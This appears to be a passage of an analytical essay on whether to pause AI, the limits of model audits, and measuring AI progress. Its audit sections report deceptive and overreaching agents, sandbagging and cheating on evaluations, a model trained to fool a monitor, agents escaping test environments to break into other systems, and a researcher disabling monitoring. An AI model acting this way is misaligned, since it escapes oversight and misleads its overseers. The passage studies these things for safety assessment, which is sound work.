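In the abstract of a revised version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". The business newsletter 2PM, in *Strategy* (2026), took the paper as a case against pausing and concluded that people should outrun risk. Yet 2PM also quotes a passage in which Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that faster growth raises transition risk if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation (z above 1). A safest rate above zero is an argument against stopping forever, but that rate could still be well below the current one.

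The exponent z is hard to measure for catastrophes that have never happened. A rough substitute would be the number of serious AI incidents per step up in capability. If that number rises when the steps come closer together, z is probably above 1. Wider use of AI would also raise the number, so the estimate would have to account for it.

### Overhang

If a government pauses the training of larger models while chips and training methods keep improving, unused potential accumulates, which is called an overhang. When the pause ends, developers can use it all at once, and AI may advance more explosively than it would have otherwise. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, lists this among the ways a pause could backfire. He adds that people would lose the chance to learn from living with weaker systems. In an extreme case, the pause would last until a dangerous model could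 run on consumer hardware, where nobody could control it.

With z equal to 2, as in the table's example, suppose four years of progress would normally add 2 points of transition risk. A two-year pause followed by two years at double speed would produce the same progress by the same date, but add 4 points. If chips and methods also stopped improving during the pause, progress would resume at its old pace. The four years' worth of progress would then take six years and add 2 points of transition risk, plus 0.4 points of extra background risk.

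If z were 1, the sudden jump would do no extra harm, because the pause and the catch-up together would add the same 2 points. The overhang argument therefore works only if speed is dangerous in itself. Anyone who accepts the argument has reason to slow down chips and methods as well, or to limit how fast developers can scale up after the pause, but not to want faster progress overall.

Part of the overhang might also never form. Companies buy AI chips partly to train larger models, so a long ban should reduce their orders, though they would still want chips to run the models they already have. A ban should also slow the development of new methods, because researchers need training runs to find out whether a method works.

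One could tell whether a pause slows the underlying progress or only stores it up by tracking how much computing power developers have during the pause and how much they need to reach a fixed test score. If the computing power they have keeps growing and the amount they need keeps falling as fast as before, the pause is only storing up progress that could come quickly once the pause ends. A pause of a few weeks would store up much less than one of several years.

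### The people who would have benefited

Bostrom's 2026 paper is mostly about another harm of delay, which is that people keep dying in the meantime. About 170,000 die every day, or 62 million a year, and he thinks superintelligent AI could cure disease and reverse ageing. He compares launching it to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal.

In his simplest calculation, people have an average of 40 years left to live. If AI could keep everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they would have an average of 1,400 years left. Launching immediately then increases life expectancy as long as the risk that AI kills everyone is below 97%, because a 3% chance of 1,400 years is worth about 40 years. The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the risk would have to be below 33%.

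When waiting makes AI safer, Bostrom's model recommends launching once the risk has fallen to

(m − n) / (m + r)

where m and n are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and r is the rate at which the risk falls. He sets m at 2.5% and n at 0.07%. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch is after about eight months, when it has fallen to 18.6%. Under Binder's model, with the same starting risk and the same safety progress, the wait was over 22 years. The main difference is that Bostrom counts ordinary deaths as part of the hazard of waiting, and Binder counts only extinction.

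Bostrom's 2.5% is one divided by 40 years. But the 62 million people who die each year are only about 0.8% of the world's population, because most people are not close to death. With 0.8% in place of 2.5%, the formula gives a wait of about eleven years. That is somewhat too long, since the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age, but the eight-month figure depends heavily on treating a child and a 90-year-old as equally likely to die next year.

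In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom considers only the interests of people who already exist. In an online discussion of the paper, he told a critic that he would not argue that this stance is correct. His earlier view was different. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of his 2014 book, he thought the state risks of the world before advanced AI were low compared with the step risk from AI, which was a big reason he didn't welcome rapid hardware progress.

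In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström criticised Bostrom's 2026 paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he called "abhorrent" in present circumstances. His description is partly accurate, since in many of Bostrom's scenarios it is best to reach advanced AI sooner than the world otherwise would, but then to pause for some months or a few years before deploying it fully. Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest during this pause, because researchers can then test the real system and use it in their work. He also says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

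The argument depends on how much safer each year of work makes AI. With a starting risk of 20%, Bostrom's formula gives an optimal delay of about two and a half years if the risk falls by half each year, eight months if it falls by 10%, and no delay if it falls by 1%. Nobody can observe the risk directly, but researchers could measure how quickly dangerous failures become rarer on a fixed set of tests. They could also track whether AI is lowering death rates. Bostrom doubts that systems just short of superintelligence would lower them quickly, since new treatments have to go through long clinical trials.

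### Losing the lead to a less careful developer

A careful developer that slows down may make its own system safer but let a less careful rival finish first. Suppose the careful developer's system would carry a 10% risk of catastrophe and its rival's 20%, and that the careful developer has an 80% chance of finishing first. The total risk is 12%. If the careful developer spends a year on safety, and this cuts its system's risk to 8% but its chance of finishing first to 60%, the total risk rises to 12.8%. The delay lowers the total risk only if that chance stays above two thirds.

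A developer with a clear lead can use part of it to pause for safety work and still finish first. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. He also wrote that it was unclear who was ahead, and that any lead was only a few months. A lead that short would allow the shortest of the pauses he recommends, but not one of several years.

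The careless developer may also be responding to the careful one. If each company speeds up because it trusts itself more than its rivals, they all build advanced AI sooner and with less safety work, and their relative positions may hardly change. A company that uses this trust to justify moving faster should therefore consider how its own speed affects everyone else's.

Binder describes a related problem, in which a government that fears for its own survival accepts more risk from AI than would be best for humanity. If the government puts its yearly chance of destruction at 1%, then in his model it launches an AI once the risk from AI falls below about 9%, although humanity would do best to wait until the risk falls to 1.9%. A safety technique that cuts the risk from 12% to 8% could then increase the total risk by leading the government to launch years too early.

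Whether a leading developer would lower the total risk by slowing down depends mostly on how its lead compares with the time the extra safety work takes, and on how much more dangerous a rival's system would be. The difference in danger is harder to measure, and a developer has an interest in overestimating it. If both systems would be equally dangerous, it doesn't matter who finishes first, so beating the rival is no reason to hurry.

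The argument is also much weaker if the rivals slow down together. Bostrom suggests that if American and Chinese projects were level, both countries might suspend large training runs for a limited time, with inspectors checking that their biggest AI centres were idle. That would work only if the inspectors knew about nearly all the computing power either side could use, since a hidden centre could let one country take the lead while the other kept its promise.

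## What an audit of a present model can and cannot show

Anyone deciding whether AI development should slow down has to judge how dangerous today's systems are. The usual method is to test each model shortly before its developer releases it.

### The steps of an audit

Suppose auditors want to know whether a new model could help a small criminal gang break into hospital networks. They chose this danger from a long list because they don't have time to test for everything. They can't test the model on real hospitals, so they build 60 imitation networks, each with a hidden flaw, and record how long a skilled person takes to break into each one.

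Next, auditors try to get the model's best performance. They give it hacking tools, experiment with prompts and let it work for hours, as a determined gang would. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* explains that researchers often test a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the public version's guardrails. Otherwise, they could mistake a refusal for inability.

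The auditors then compare the results with a threshold the developer set in advance, such as breaking into half of the networks that take a professional a full day to break into. They report the results and how hard they tried, and the developer decides whether to release the model, add safeguards or hold it back.

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, lists several things that affect when to test, including the kind of danger, planned increases in model size and whether the developer could reverse a release. Since a company can't recall published weights, it has more reason to test thoroughly before publishing them.

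Audit results often do not settle whether or how to release a model. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Nobody had shown that the models would give such help.

### What a good audit establishes

Success on a test is strong evidence. If the model gets into the imitation networks without cheating, it has that ability. Failure is much weaker evidence. Suppose the model fails at all 60 networks, with one attempt at each. If its chance of success is the same every time and the attempts are independent, the auditors can say with 95% confidence that this chance is below 5%. But at 5% per attempt, a gang that can try 50 times, and can tell when it has got in, would succeed about 92% of the time. (The attempts may not be independent,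 of course. A model that lacks some essential piece of knowledge will probably fail 50 times as surely as once.)

The result also covers only what the auditors tested. Stanford HAI, a university institute for AI research, recommends checking whether people's claims match what they tested. Its example is GPQA, a respected set of science questions that people often use to support inflated claims about AI reasoning. Similarly, a model that breaks into undefended test networks might fail against a hospital with an alert security team.

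Good auditors also check their own measurements. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before release, it had an AI system review the model's reasoning. The review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose, and exposed many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) for June to August warns that extending this approach to more capable models will take considerable work.

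### How quickly tests wear out

A benchmark distinguishes between models only while the best ones still get some of it wrong. ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve completely, looked unlikely to saturate soon when it launched in March 2026, because the best model scored 0.5%. By July the best score was about 30%, and in September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7%. This is the score that the ARC Prize Foundation, which makes the test, treats as comparable with earlier ones (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026).

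The best model solved about 5% of FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's hardest set of mathematics problems, when the set launched in July 2025. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch had found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and replaced the original 50 Tier 4 problems with a corrected set of 43. But even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer, a perfect model would have scored about 58%, so faulty questions can't explain most of the rise.

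New tests take time to build. In its *Progress Report* (2025) for September to November, METR noted that most of the tasks behind its original measurements took people eight hours or less, and that frontier models could already complete many of them. It was building longer ones. A year later it published results that include much longer tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR had previously found that the length of task models could complete doubled every four months, a rate that would have produced an eightfold increase during that year. METR's own account of these results, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), warns that such capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

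Some tasks are still too hard for models. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Tasks that require judgement may therefore stay informative for longer, but METR's researchers had to score the designs themselves, which is much slower than an automatic check.

If a model scores near the maximum on a test of a dangerous skill, its developer can no longer argue that the model is too weak to do harm and has to rely on safeguards instead. But the test no longer shows how strong those safeguards need to be.

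### Abilities that arrive after the test

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the ARC Prize Foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. On the same day, it scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the information a model works with. An auditor with only the standard harness would have missed more than a third of what the model could do on this test.

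*Position: Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "non-model gains" for improvements that don't depend on a better base model. One source is extra computing power when the model answers. With a new way of combining many attempts, the small open model Qwen3-4B performed as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. Another open model, DeepSeek-V3.2, beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens, the word fragments in which models write. Gains like these also shorten the adaptation window, because open models can catch up with closed ones without further training.

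Better software around a model can add abilities too. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep combined a language model with tools such as a code browser and a debugger, and was the first agent of its kind to find a previously unknown software vulnerability. In autumn 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex system for misusing Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Once someone publishes instructions for building such a system, anyone can copy it.

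Some users also have assets that no auditor has, such as classified data. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would have. They acknowledge that the effect of secret data is very hard to estimate.

These examples show that gains from outside the model can be large, but not that they usually are. Goemans and colleagues say that most systems built on frontier models don't meaningfully advance the frontier, and they take seriously the objection that the base model may remain the main constraint. Nine of the paper's eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, which may have an interest in sharing responsibility with the people who build on its models. Even so, the two ARC-AGI-3 scores suggest that the problem is real.

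Goemans and colleagues suggest that auditors ask what an attacker with given resources could get out of a model in a given time, rather than what the absolute limit of its abilities is. For the hospital gang, the limits might be $10,000 of computing and three months of work. The answer would be reliable only until computing became much cheaper or somebody published a better tool, so the auditors would have to retest the model even if its developer never changed it.

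### Models that recognise tests

Models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. An evaluation can underestimate a model that underperforms on purpose or overestimate one that cheats. A model may also behave better when it detects a test, which would have little effect on a measurement of its hacking skill but could invalidate an audit of whether it tends to deceive its users.

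Auditors can examine a model's written reasoning. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that the most advanced models of early 2026 relied on reasoning in ordinary language for hard tasks, so monitoring that reasoning was likely to work. It also found that agents routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete hard tasks, or to appear to have completed them. METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios.

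It isn't clear how long this check will keep working. In METR's 2025 experiments, models with longer time horizons, which can complete longer tasks, were better both at monitoring other models and at evading monitors. METR also described a result in which a model with 8 billion parameters was trained directly against a monitor based on GPT-4o and learned to fool it, though GPT-4o may be 25 times the model's size. A developer that trains models to satisfy a monitor could therefore make the monitor useless to auditors.

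### Harm before release

An audit before release comes too late if the model does harm while it is still inside the company. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had escaped from their test environments and broken into another company's systems during an evaluation of their cyber capabilities. The models included one that OpenAI had not yet released, and none was a version the public could use. NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026) reports that investigators found several other escapes. Testing models earlier would help only if the tests are secure.

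A developer's public models can also fail to show a change in the pace of progress. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic came largely from three models that finished training between July and October 2026. Anthropic had released none of them. Someone who saw only the public models could still argue that capability had jumped once and the rate of progress had otherwise stayed the same. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the internal models make that argument untenable.

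### Auditing a whole developer

In late 2025, METR planned to assess AI companies periodically, whether or not they were about to release anything. It tried this with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. Each also shared non-public information about how it used and monitored AI and how fast capabilities were rising. METR published the results in May as its Frontier Risk Report.

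METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether AI agents inside the companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had all three for a small one, but could not have made it very hard to shut down. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that the evidence on motive included 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

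METR could also test safeguards, which an audit of a model alone would miss. One of its researchers spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. But the monitoring would have caught the researcher almost immediately if it had also covered their notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to get past the monitoring this way, because they do much of their planning in writing.

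METR considers periodically assessing a company "much more promising" for risks from misaligned AI than assessing a single model when it is publicly released, though it still does both. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

The companies had considerable control over the pilot. Any of them could have left silently before approving the use of its information, so readers can't tell from the report whether another company started and dropped out. The companies could also remove non-public details, and METR mentioned a removal only if it judged it highly relevant to its conclusions. METR takes no payment for this work, but it depends on the companies for access. It admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

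Outside auditors can still catch weaknesses in a company's own account. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automating AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of problems including its sample size and framing.

In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic's next report that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed its early-warning threshold. The review came sixteen weeks after the date it applied to, and by then Anthropic had finished training two newer models. More access didn't remove the uncertainty either, since METR's *Independent Assessment of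 AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that much of Anthropic's nonpublic evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### How much evidence is enough

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act too early on AI may entrench measures that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society vulnerable to serious harm.

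Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025) argue in *Advancing Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that steering AI well requires evidence-based policy, and warn that evidence doesn't automatically inform policy. Early rules can also rest on evidence, so this argument doesn't by itself justify waiting. Others go further and argue that precautions against AI are often premature and overly restrictive, and likely to block its benefits, a view that AI Frontiers' *Smokescreen* describes and then disputes.

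The case for waiting to legislate is reasonable, because rules are hard to repeal and auditors will know more next year. The thresholds based on training compute are already becoming outdated, and a legislature that had waited might have chosen a better measure.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that evidence is irreplaceable, but too high a standard of evidence leads policymakers to systematically neglect certain risks. Statistics soon accumulate for frequent, visible harms but not for a rare catastrophe that has yet to happen, and evidence about unreleased models stays inside the companies that develop them. They also point out that opponents of regulation used the language of "evidence-based policy" to play down the dangers of tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985.

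The historical comparison shows that people can misuse a demand for evidence, but not that they are doing so now. Transformer suspected this kind of misuse in the debate over SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill. Many who called for evidence-based policy doubted that AI might ever pose catastrophic risks, and their position implied that lawmakers should ignore such risks until they learned more. These sceptics might still be right, so they have to be answered with evidence about AI.

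Much of the dispute is about who must prove what. If a government requires proof of harm before it acts, the developer in the hospital example can release its model after 60 failed attempts. If it requires proof of safety, the developer can never release the model, because no number of failed attempts rules out success. A sensible standard lies between these and depends on the costs. In an earlier example, being caught unprepared cost 20 times as much as preparing, so a 5% chance of danger, which is far from proof, was enough to justify preparing.

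The two sides should be able to agree on rules that produce evidence. The online version of *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* makes this the first objective of regulation. For example, after the summer's incidents, METR proposed that companies log such incidents systematically and that independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. Investigators would ask which safeguards were active, how the agent's reasoning developed and whether something in its training caused the misbehaviour. A rule like this is useful even if the risks turn out to be small, because the investigations would help show that.

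### Harms that are already happening

Another objection to anticipation is that forecasts of future dangers draw attention away from people whom AI is harming now. Criminals already use AI for fraud, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery, and Bengio and colleagues note that there is still limited systematic data on how common and severe these harms are. Experts and legislators have limited time, so work on hypothetical systems could leave these gaps in the data unfilled.

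Bengio and colleagues' review shows how priorities can shift. The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, but the 2026 edition left these out to concentrate on risks at the frontier of capability, though it kept fraud and intimate imagery. The team wanted to complement other work, including that of a United Nations scientific panel. This division makes sense as long as someone else covers the omitted topics.

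The objection also applies to audits, because auditors who test only for catastrophic dangers will learn nothing about biased hiring decisions. It is most convincing when a forecast would divert money from victims to an expensive defence that may never be needed. It is much weaker for incident reporting or better tests, which can help with both present and future harms.

### How audits and forecasts depend on each other

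Audits supply the past measurements that forecasters extrapolate from. The effect of an audit's errors on a forecast depends on whether they stay constant. Suppose the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, and each audit measures only half that length. A forecaster will get the pace right but expect every milestone four months later than it arrives. If auditors improve over a year from measuring half the length to measuring all of it, the measured length will grow sixteenfold instead of eightfold, and the doubling time will appear to be three months. Auditors can reduce this error by retesting an old model with their new tools, since any improvement in its score must come from the tools.

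Auditors can also use later audits to check earlier forecasts. In May 2026 METR predicted that rogue deployments could become substantially harder to shut down "in the coming months", and it can test this by repeating the assessment. If an audit doesn't find a capability by the expected date, the forecast may have been wrong, or the auditors may not have tried hard enough. They can investigate by giving the model more attempts, better tools and more computing power before anyone relaxes a safeguard.

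## Measuring how fast capability is rising

To measure the pace of AI progress, researchers have to compare models released years apart, most of which were never tested on the same benchmarks. Many benchmarks that were hard in 2023 are now saturated, and a 2023 model would score close to zero on the ones that still distinguish the best models.

### From many benchmarks to one scale

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, describes how to stitch many benchmarks together into one long scale. This is the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Each model has a single ability, θ. Each benchmark has a difficulty, b, and a slope, a, which determines how sharply scores rise with ability. A model's expected score on a benchmark is

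score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (θ − b)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. None of the abilities, difficulties or slopes is known in advance, so a computer adjusts them all together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones.

Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy benchmark and 12% on a medium one, and a new model scores 88% on the medium benchmark and 50% on a hard one. If every slope is 0.1, the medium benchmark is 20 points harder than the easy one, and the hard one is 20 points harder than the medium one, so the new model is 40 points above the old one. The easy and hard benchmarks alone could not have shown this, because the new model would score 98% on the easy one and the old model would score 2% on the hard one.

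The formula doesn't fix the zero of the scale or the size of a point. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty, for example, leaves all the predicted scores unchanged. Epoch AI therefore sets the scale by assigning 130 to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5.

A gain of 15 points multiplies a model's odds of success by e^(15a), which is about 4.5 if the slope a is 0.1. That would raise a score of 27% to 62%, but a score of 88% to only 97%. The same improvement looks large on one benchmark and small on another, so raw scores are a poor guide to the pace of progress.

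The two anchors also give a rough yearly rate. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, about 1.13 years later. A gain of 20 points in that time is about 18 points a year, so a gain of 15 points would take about ten months. But if one of the scores were off by 3 points, the rate could be as low as 15 points a year. Researchers get a more reliable rate by fitting a line to the scores of many models.

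A different pair of anchors would stretch early and late gains equally, so it could not create or hide an acceleration. The formula's shape matters more, because another formula might stretch the top of the scale more than the bottom. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports that estimated ability rose in a straight line over the years, even though the calculation used no data on dates or computing power, which is some reason to trust this formula.

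### Testing for acceleration

A curve that can bend will usually fit past scores better than a straight line, even if the bend only reflects noise. A fairer test is to fit both to the earlier scores and compare their predictions with later scores held back from the fitting.

Suppose the best score starts at 120 and then reaches 125, 130, 135, 145 and 155 at six-month intervals. A researcher tries a straight line (score = c + d × t), a line with a break where the slope changes, and a hyperbola (score = c + d / (T − t)). The hyperbola rises faster and faster, and becomes infinite at the date T. With the best fit to those six scores, the curves make these predictions:

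| Curve | Six months after the last score | Eighteen months after |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 159 | 173 |
| Line with a break | 165 | 185 |
| Hyperbola | 170 | 228 |

If the next model scores 164, the line with a break will have made the best prediction. But a single model can easily be a few points above or below the trend, so that score wouldn't rule out the hyperbola. The two curves are only 5 points apart after six months, but 43 after eighteen. The data can therefore show that progress has sped up long before they can show whether it will keep speeding up.

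### Epoch AI's test of four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared eight curves in this way, including the three above. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data, used the fit to predict all later data, then added one more observation and repeated the process. It decided beforehand to judge the curves mainly by their prediction errors over the following six months.

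It did this for four measures. They were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a programming benchmark. (On a logarithmic scale, a time horizon that doubles at regular intervals is a straight line, so an upward bend means that the doubling time is getting shorter.)

The first three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023. Two separate straight lines gave the best predictions, one for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and one for all other models. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so Epoch AI could not give a precise growth rate.

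A company that releases models more often can seem to be progressing faster, because each small gain appears sooner. Epoch AI checked for this by drawing straight lines between successive record scores and comparing daily values. This and three other ways of preparing the data gave broadly the same result.

Epoch AI attributes the acceleration to reasoning models but cannot isolate which of their features mattered. Within a few months, developers began to use more computing power when models answer, to have models write out their reasoning, and to rely more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Reinforcement learning works well for mathematics and programming because computers can check the answers automatically.

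WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, and Epoch AI notes that developers have not focused on this kind of work. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they covered very different skills.

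An acceleration caused by a new training method may also end. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year (doubling every 3.6 months), compared with about threefold (doubling every 7.6 months) before 2024. The post predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizable fraction of spending on computing. While reinforcement learning is a small part of the budget, a developer can spend ten times as much on it without adding much to the total. Once it is a large part, spending on it can grow only as fast as the budget.

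### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Epoch AI studied models that the public could use. METR had a rare chance to study models inside a company, Anthropic, where it worked from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It published its assessment on 5 November 2026.

METR received benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of training compute, and historical data on how efficiently Anthropic trains its models. It also saw headcounts, line counts for code, spending on AI agents, internal surveys, and documents about research that AI had done on its own. METR's list, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, also includes about 15 interviews with key staff. The interviews' predefined scope excluded particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld relevant information in a few cases.

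The main published measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. dprkay (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026) redrew METR's chart and put the new trend at 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before October 2025.

METR's overall judgement is a little more cautious. It thinks Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. A range wider than the confidence interval is sensible because the interval accounts for scatter around the trend lines, but not for a poor choice of benchmarks or baseline.

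*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, says that METR tried different statistical methods, changed the set of benchmarks and left out certain models, and that almost every version gave a result near two. The result is therefore fairly stable, as long as the AECI measures the right thing.

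Anthropic made cuts to the report, so outsiders cannot check most of the key evidence. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* also mentions disagreements and uncertainty within METR, though METR as an organisation believed the rate had doubled. According to ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. His agreement is some evidence for those conclusions because he has seen the missing material, but he is also a co-founder of the company METR was assessing.

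### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic uses more computing power every year, but it did so before October 2025 too. Steady growth in compute can explain steady progress, but not a doubling in its speed.

METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, a figure that Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) also reports. This means 80% of the increase in pace, not of all progress. If Anthropic's pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and without it Anthropic would still be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. This assumes that the effects of the different causes can be added together, which may not be true.

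Most of the reasoning behind the 80% is missing from the public version, but Rodriguez describes what remains. A hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but METR did not think they explained why it had lasted so long. The acceleration also began at about the time Claude became good enough to write code on its own for hours. The timing suggests that AI help contributed, but better coding tools would take a while to produce better models, so the change seems to have come too quickly for AI help to be the only cause. METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025.

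Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI mostly assists them and rarely contributes on its own. In informal Slack polls, employees using the company's most capable internal model estimated, on average, that it made them around 12 times as productive. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. METR treated the answers as very weak evidence because employees gave them little thought and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by as much.

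Other surveys give reason to discount such answers. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents said AI had made them three times as fast at the median but had raised the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times. Someone who uses AI to write ten extra reports is faster, but the extra reports may not be worth much. One reason METR gave for doubting an earlier survey of Anthropic staff, in its review of the company's February report, was that well-calibrated answers are hard to get.

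Even so, a very large gain for each researcher may be just what a doubling requires. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the full version. She made a rough calculation, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains:

1. Capability grows through better software and through more training compute. If software produced half of the earlier growth and compute still grows at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast for the total to double. If software produced two thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, because the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.
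2. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, the pace of software progress grows with the square root of labour. To make software progress 2 to 3 times as fast, labour has to become 4 to 9 times as productive.
3. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more work. Cotra therefore puts the gain needed by October at about 10 times, though she calls this very uncertain.

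Her figure is close to the 12 that employees reported. Thomas Kwa of METR reached a much lower minimum by looking at code output. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) assumes that each line is as good as before and accounts for coding being only part of research. All his models then imply that coding agents have made researchers more than twice as productive. Others at METR dispute this conclusion.

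If the gain were slightly more than twofold, the first two steps of Cotra's calculation would imply that overall progress is only about 20 to 30% faster. Kwa's figure is a minimum, applies to an earlier period and covers only coding agents, so it doesn't refute METR. But it does show that the estimate of overall progress depends heavily on whether researchers' productivity has risen by a factor of 2 or of 10.

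Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that if faster progress is not due to AI adding much research labour, then the same effort must be producing more progress than expected, as it did when reinforcement learning took off. He also notes that research doubled in speed without running out of computing power for experiments. This is evidence against the strongest claims that such a shortage would prevent any acceleration, though it could still do so later.

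### What unreleased models add

A constant delay before release, like a constant error in audits, doesn't distort the measured pace. But if the delay grows from one month to four over a year, twelve months of progress will appear to outsiders to take fifteen, so they will underestimate the pace by 20%.

Anthropic's estimates rose as it added newer models to the data. The document released with Claude Opus 5.5 in September gave an acceleration of at least 1.5 times, according to Mowshowitz, and the one for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR's estimate of 1.9 is higher because it includes models that Anthropic had not yet released. The acceleration may have been growing, but the rise could also be chance, because all three figures lie within METR's confidence interval.

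Companies may test a stronger version of a model than the one they release, so the trend line will be too steep if its early part consists mostly of public models and its late part includes internal ones. Two of the internal models have the same dates as public ones, and dprkay took each pair to be versions of the same underlying model. The internal versions scored 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, which is about three weeks of progress at the current rate.

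The three-week gap has little effect on the estimate. Even if all of it were spurious, removing it would reduce the year's gain from 29 points to about 27, and the acceleration from 1.9 to roughly 1.8. The three unreleased models matter more as evidence against a single jump, because there are few recent models of any kind.

### A single jump or a steeper line

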